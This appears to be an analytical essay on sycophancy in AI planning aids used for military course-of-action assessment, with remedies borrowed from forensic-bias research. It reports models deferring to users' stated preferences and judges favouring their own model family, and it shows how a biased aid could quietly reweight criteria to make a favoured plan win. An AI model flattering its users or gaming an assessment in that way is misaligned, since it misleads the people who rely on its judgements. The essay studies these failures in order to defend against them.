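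In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials interviewed by Newsweek put more of the blame on people and say that the systems largely performed as programmed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that the targeting systems mainly served to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He says they did not address whether faster and larger strikes would win the war, and that leaders confused generating targets with winning. If that is right, the tools efficiently pursued an aim that nobody had set them to check. This would explain the outcome without sycophancy, but it does not rule sycophancy out, since a model can perform exactly as its developers trained it and still be sycophantic.

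The evidence supporting the warnings therefore comes much more from experiments with general-purpose models than from anything known to have happened in Iran. Srivatsan wants models to argue routinely against the commander's preferred course of action. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that developers can never fully remove sycophancy through design, so militaries must also train users.

### Treating models as subordinates

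Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is more optimistic than the Fort Polk captains about how much a commander can delegate. Nichols wants the military to treat AI agents (models with tools and memory for carrying out tasks) as subordinates who receive a commander's intent and act on it. The evidence comes from Nichols's hobby of running AI agents at home since 2023. There are now dozens of these agents, and they look for underpriced computer hardware to buy.

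These agents may well follow intent successfully. But an owner buying hardware soon sees whether the price was good, while a brigade doesn't find out whether it chose the right crossing until it crosses. Carrying out a sensible intent is also a different skill from noticing a bad one, as in the tests of COA-GPT.

Nichols argues more convincingly that commanders should certify agents task by task. Nichols infers this from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. By the same reasoning, a staff would have to test separately whether a model that drafts excellent orders also judges the commander's favourite crossing fairly.

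Staffs may have little time for such tests. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A presidential memorandum in June made assurance, which includes checking that AI systems are reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or funding to it. Newer models have sometimes responded to a user's stated preference quite differently from older ones, so a brigade that tests its planning aid in the spring may have to repeat the tests when a new model arrives in the summer.

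## Ways to keep the commander's preference out of the assessment

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to flatter the commander. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested this kind of instruction on six models and found that it reduced sycophancy only moderately and could make it worse. Other methods control what the assessor (an officer or a model) sees, or ask the assessor for something more specific than independence. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them in a military headquarters, but forensic laboratories have a similar problem and have studied some of the same ideas.

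### Judging first and hearing the context later

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

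Some laboratories use a case manager to keep information that the examination doesn't require, such as a confession, away from the examiner. But the examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprints eventually, and these can also bias the reading of a smudged print from the crime scene. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposes linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies the crime-scene print, marks its features and records a level of confidence in them before seeing the suspect's print.

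An assessor never needs to hear that the commander likes the northern crossing. If the commander says the enemy holds the north weakly, the assessor has to check that claim, but should first record what the intelligence shows without it.

An earlier version of the method let examiners make unlimited later changes if they documented them. Dror and colleagues wanted tighter rules, because documentation makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it. It could also send any change to a high-confidence judgement to a second examiner for blind review. Suppose an assessor is confident that the northern crossing takes six hours, then cuts the estimate to three after reading the commander's claim about the enemy. Under the last rule, an officer who hasn't seen the claim would check the new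 figure.

In *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014) recorded how 170 practising examiners worked when software made them mark up one print before seeing the second. Each examiner received 22 pairs of prints. In 90.3% of identifications, the examiner added or deleted features after seeing the second print. The study observed one false identification, in which the examiner had added almost all the matching features at that later stage. The fixed order didn't prevent this error, but the record of changes would have helped a reviewer spot it.

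Such changes don't prove bias. When examiners did not make an identification, they added features more often if the two prints really came from the same person, so some additions were probably features they had missed at first. The study also had no group that worked without the fixed order, so it can't show whether the order reduces errors.

According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI adopted a more linear approach partly because it had mistakenly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who was not involved. Ulery and colleagues recount that the first examiner reinterpreted five of the original seven points to fit Mayfield's print.

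Other attempts to reduce error by changing the order of evidence have had mixed results outside the laboratory. *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures* (Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues, 2019) cites police line-ups, where much of the laboratory research favoured showing witnesses one person at a time but field studies gave unclear or contrary results.

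People can also disagree about the order in which to review evidence. A later version of linear sequential unmasking starts with whatever evidence is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's statement in an abuse case (*Evaluating the validity of testimony*, 2024). About a third would read the transcript of the interview before watching the recording, and nearly as many would do the reverse. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. A staff could likewise disagree about whether to read a patrol report or the intelligence summary first.

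Recording an early judgement also carries a risk, because an assessor who has written down "six hours" may be too slow to revise it when good new evidence arrives. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which students acting as jurors tended to stick to their earlier tentative verdict.

### Sorting the guidance

A planner who attends the commander's briefing can act as the case manager, who goes through the guidance sentence by sentence and marks each part as an aim, a limit, acceptable risk, a factual claim or a preference, as in the six remarks about the river. Priorities such as "speed matters most" go with the aims. If a sentence could be either an order or an opinion, the planner asks the commander which it is. The assessor receives the aims, limits and acceptable risk at the start and the factual claims after recording a first estimate, but never receives the preferences.

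*Not One Belief* (2026) separated a stance, such as "I think you are wrong", from a suggested answer, which earlier experiments had usually combined. It found that, for short factual answers, naming the answer accounted for almost all of the persuasive effect. No one has tested this on military guidance, but if planning questions work the same way, deleting "I like" from "I like the northern crossing, so look at it closely" would do very little to reduce the sentence's influence. The planner should remove the whole sentence and list every permitted site in the same amount of detail.

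Sorting a page of guidance probably takes minutes, plus a question or two for the commander. But the planner knows the commander's preference and may classify "use the northern route if possible" as a limit. Two officers could sort the same page separately and take any disagreements to the commander. A model could do one of the sorts, as long as the staff never uses that conversation for the assessment.

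### Giving one planner only the limits

The first planner passes the sorted guidance in stages to a second planner who did not attend the briefing. The second planner opens a new conversation with the model, turns off any memory of earlier users, and enters the mission, the limits and the intelligence. The model estimates crossing times, losses and risks for every course of action (COA), and the planner saves the result with a confidence level for each estimate. The first planner then hands over the commander's factual claims and any supporting reports, and the second planner records what changes and why. The commander receives both versions of the estimates.

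*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used a similar sequence on models. It first recorded each model's own moral judgement, then varied how far an opposing view was from that judgement, who was said to hold the view, and how many other agents supported it. Measuring the later shifts required that first record.

The first version of the assessment has to stay unchanged, because *Challenging the Evaluator* found that models readily defer to an objection in a follow-up message. If someone tells the model the commander's preference and asks whether its estimates still hold, a revised answer is weak evidence that the estimates were wrong.

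A new conversation is also safer than telling the model to disregard something said earlier. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines cases where an assistant's impression of a user from earlier exchanges conflicts with the user's current instruction. A planner who types "forget what I said about the north" creates such a conflict. Starting again takes only the few minutes needed to paste in the documents.

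The limits can reveal the preference even in a new conversation. Most planners could tell which site the commander likes from a ban on the southern bridge, a bridgehead "north of the town" and bridging equipment already moving north. The staff can check for this by asking the second planner to guess the favourite. With three COAs, a blind guess is right a third of the time, so the probability of getting eight or more right in ten exercises by chance is about 0.3%. A high success rate wouldn't prove a leak, though, because the planner might guess the best plan and the commander might prefer it because it is the best.

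If the limits reveal the commander's preference, the staff still can't hide them, because the plan has to stay within them. The staff can ask the commander whether a limit could be more general, such as "a bridgehead on the east bank".

This method takes a second planner away from other work, and a small headquarters may not be able to spare one. It also fails if the two planners share a desk. Most staff officers know what their commander tends to favour, so the team may be able to withhold that preference only from the model.

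### Fixing the weights before scoring

Suppose three plans meet every limit: the northern crossing, the central crossing and a ferry on rafts. The staff scores each plan out of ten on speed, low losses and supply.

| Plan | Speed | Low losses | Supply | Total, equal weights | Total, speed doubled | Total, speed tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Centre | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 27 | 33 |
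| Ferry | 5 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 24 | 29 |

With equal weights, the centre beats the north 21 to 18. If speed counts double, the two tie at 27, and if it counts triple, the north wins 36 to 33. The guidance "speed matters most" permits either weight. An aid that has information about the commander's preference for the north could therefore triple the weight on speed and report a win for the north without entering any false scores or contradicting the guidance.

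To prevent this, the commander should set the weights before anyone scores a plan. Commanders may find abstract weights hard to choose, so a planner could instead ask how many extra casualties an earlier arrival is worth. If the commander can't be reached, the aid can report the weight at which the answer changes. Give losses and supply a weight of one each and speed a weight of w. The totals are then

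North: 9w + 9

Centre: 6w + 15

and they are equal when w = 2. The aid can report that the north is better only if speed counts more than twice as much as each of the other criteria.

Fixing the weights does not keep preference out of the scores. If the north deserves 8 for speed instead of 9, its total is 8w + 9, where w is the weight on speed, and it beats the centre only when w is above 3. With w fixed at 2.5, scoring the north one point too high for speed makes it win instead of the centre.

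Fixing the criteria also makes a model's scoring more consistent. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that locking the rubric, the written scoring guide, reduces inconsistency without retraining. It also cites a study in which small changes to a rubric's wording altered models' verdicts on the safety of the same behaviour. The staff should therefore fix the exact wording of the criteria as well as their names.

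Even the order in which a prompt lists the plans and criteria can change the assessment. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested six models as judges and found that rubric order alone changed the top choice on 15% to 41% of prompts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends comparing each pair of answers twice with their positions swapped and, if the winner changes, declaring a tie or asking a person to decide. Three plans and three criteria can each appear in six orders, so covering every combination takes 36 runs. A model can complete these quickly, but a person still has to read the results.

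If the commander's favourite plan has already shaped the weights, the staff can still report the break-even weight, which shows how much the result depends on the chosen weights.

### Reporting what a limit costs

The ban on the southern bridge keeps it out of every COA, but the staff can still tell the commander what the ban costs:

cost of a limit = best score without the limit − best score with it

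If a plan that used the bridge would score 25 at equal weights, and the centre scores 21, the ban lowers the score by 4 points. The commander can then decide whether the reason for the ban justifies that loss.

The staff can make this calculation without disobeying the order. After the normal comparison, a planner lifts one limit in a separate conversation and has the model score the best plan now possible, using the same criteria and weights. The staff records the result in a short note outside the COAs and does not develop the bridge plan. A four-point difference in score means little by itself, so the note should also state the practical difference, such as how many hours and casualties the bridge would save.

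The 4-point loss from the ban depends on the weights. Suppose the bridge plan's 25 points are 8 for speed, 8 for low losses and 9 for supply. With speed tripled, it would score 41 against 36 for the north, and the loss would be 5 points. The estimate is also rough because nobody has worked out the bridge plan in detail, and an aid biased towards the north could easily score the bridge too low. Whoever scores it should not know which plan the commander prefers.

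Two limits can also hide each other's effect. If the bridge plan also needs a road that the guidance reserves for another brigade, lifting either limit alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Testing the limits in pairs would reveal this, but eight limits make 28 pairs, so a busy staff would test only those that seem related.

A planning aid should not calculate how much a plan's score would improve without a legal ban. The commander cannot trade the law of armed conflict for a better score, so the figure would invite the wrong decision. The commander can't lift a limit set by a higher headquarters either, but the figure may help in asking for a change. Once the commander has read the note reporting a ban's effect and kept the ban, repeating the note in every later product would amount to lobbying against that decision.

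### Scoring plans without knowing the favourite

Before a model or officer scores the plans, a planner who takes no part in the scoring can give each plan a random letter and remove labels such as "commander's concept". The planner also puts every plan into the same template, with fields for timings, losses and risks, and restores the labels only after the scorer has submitted the results.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used blind scoring as its baseline. Ten models each scored 300 items three times without being told who had produced them. Blind scoring doesn't remove every cause of favouritism. According to the survey of rubrics, models favour output from their own model family even under objective criteria, and have accepted wrong answers at rates of up to 50%. A staff that uses one company's model to draft plans should therefore use another company's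 model to score them.

It also helps if the plan doesn't appear to belong to the person asking. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, seven models responded to 200 personal conflicts. When the story was the user's own, they left out between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements they had made when it was a stranger's. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer. However, only the stranger's version asked the models to evaluate the conduct, which may explain some of the gap.

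If removing the preference is impractical, the planner can avoid stating it in the first person. *When Truth Is Overridden* found much less sycophancy when a wrong opinion began with "they believe" instead of "I believe". *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting strategies in longer conversations. Having the model adopt a third-person perspective cut sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates, though that is the best result in one setting. "One planner proposes" is also safer wording than "the brigade commander proposes", because credible sources swayed models in tests by Shapira and colleagues.

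A plan's text may still reveal that it is the commander's preferred option. If the staff has spent two days on the northern option and two hours on the ferry option, the northern plan will be longer and more polished. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer of two answers to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. In a military plan this could remove the list of risks, so using the same fields for every plan is a better solution. This won't make up for missing analysis, though, and the scorer may rightly mark the ferry option down because nobody has worked out its supply.

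Pass-or-fail screening needs the same protection from the commander's preference. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, slightly lowering the threshold for declaring a forensic match can greatly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. A staff that accepts slightly weaker force ratios for the commander's plan could likewise approve an infeasible crossing without changing any of its calculations.

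A second officer can check the first officer's assessment by scoring the plans without seeing the first officer's scores. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes this method, called blind verification, as a way to stop one examiner's conclusion from influencing another. The drawback is that the second officer has to spend time scoring the plans.

A simulation provides stronger protection if the staff agrees on the water depth, vehicle speeds and enemy options before loading any plan, and then runs every plan against the same enemy actions. But building a usable simulation of a real river takes data and skilled operators that a brigade may not have. If the staff enters an optimistic depth for the ford, the result will be optimistic too. The score covers only what the designers chose to count, which was Gallitelli's main complaint about COA-GPT.

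### Asking what would make the plan fail

The methods so far try to hide the preference, but a staff can also make the assessor look for evidence against the preferred plan. For each COA, the assessor lists the assumptions that would make it fail if they were wrong, with the value at which it fails, the current evidence, and who can check it by when. An entry for the northern COA might read: "Fails if the water is deeper than 1.2 metres. Last measured four days ago. Engineers can measure again by 1800."

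Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether models become less sycophantic if, before answering, they work out what they would say if the prompt had suggested the opposite. They measured sycophancy by how far a model's agreement shifts between wording that favours a claim and wording that opposes it. The method brought sycophancy close to zero in all six models without making them less responsive to real evidence, and it clearly outperformed a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. For the river crossing, a model told that the commander likes the north would first consider what it would estimate if the commander liked the centre. The result concerns wording, so it doesn't show that the method would find a hidden flaw in a plan.

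Officers can use a similar exercise. In *Do Not Trust Your Gut*, Davitch recommends asking what evidence would disprove a belief, and cites several studies in which people who deliberately considered the opposite were less susceptible to anchoring. His example is Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff before the First World War, who never had his subordinates plan for fighting Russia and Serbia at the same time, as Austria-Hungary had to do in 1914. Davitch's first step is to slow down, which is the main drawback for a staff with a deadline.

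The Marine Corps' revised method goes further by having officers plan as the enemy leader and try to defeat the plan.

Objections produced on demand can be as uninformative as agreement. A model told to produce five objections will produce five whether the plan is good or bad, so the number of objections is not evidence against the plan. Commanders who have read several such lists may stop reading them. A staff can make the lists more useful by requiring the same kind of list for every COA and keeping only objections that someone can check and that would change the ranking or the plan. It can also occasionally plant a known flaw in a practice plan to test the model. If the model lists five generic risks and misses the flaw, the staff learns that the model's objections have little value.

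### Training models and users

Kwik proposes that both developers and militaries act to reduce sycophancy. Developers would train models on examples in which someone challenges a mistaken assumption, and penalise inaccurate answers that agree with the user. Militaries would teach officers about the risk and how to avoid wording that triggers agreement. Kwik also wants procedures that limit the damage when both kinds of training fail. In one of his examples, a model tells an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just taken shelter there. He presents the article as an initial, theoretical perspective and has not tested the proposals.

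*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reports that training models on artificial examples reduced their agreement with users' opinions. This worked best when the researchers left out examples containing claims the model couldn't judge for itself. That is a problem for planning aids, which often have to judge claims about an enemy or a river that they can't verify. Mohsin and colleagues used five rewards, each of which controlled a different part of the model's behaviour, so separate rewards could help keep a model from ignoring good evidence along with opinions.

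A brigade can train its own officers, and the experiments on wording suggest teaching them to ask questions instead of making statements, leave out expressions of certainty, and avoid writing "we think". A staff could also use software to turn statements into questions, as Dubois and colleagues did, so that tired officers don't have to remember.

Warning people about sycophancy is unlikely to be enough. *The AI Remembers You but the Governance Audit Doesn't* describes a mathematical model from MIT in which a perfectly rational user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and sees only true information. The user can still drift into false beliefs because the chatbot selects facts that support what the user already thinks. Officers therefore need practice in procedures that bring in the information the chatbot leaves out, such as asking for the same analysis of every site.

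Commanders may benefit most from training, since the mixed guidance comes from them. A commander who says "that's an order", "that's a report from the patrol" or "that's just my view" has already done much of the sorting between orders, reports and opinions. Commanders can still give their opinions, but they need to notice which kind of statement they are making.

### When time is short

No brigade can do all of this in twenty hours. Very few forensic laboratories have successfully introduced significant measures against bias either, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025). It describes a pilot in which Costa Rican document examiners used linear sequential unmasking, training and blind tests.

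In *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, Camilleri, Abarno and colleagues (2019) assessed the risk of bias across several disciplines at a South Australian laboratory. They concluded that measures requiring a lot of resources would bring limited benefit, but that every laboratory should adopt simple, cheap ones. This conclusion calls for some caution because the organisation they were judging would have to pay for the measures. Their approach still makes sense for a staff, which can save the resource-intensive ones for comparing COAs.

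A planner with one hour left could ask the commander whether the remark about the north is an order, put the sorted guidance into a new conversation, and have the model list what would make each plan fail. If the remark is an order, the staff can spend the whole hour on how the northern plan might fail.

A staff can use exercises to find out whether the slower methods are worth the time. It could run both its normal assessment and a blind one, and record how often the recommended COA differs. Because models' answers vary between runs, it would also need to know how often two runs of the normal assessment differ. If the blind assessment never changed the recommendation in twenty exercises, the true rate of changed recommendations could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.
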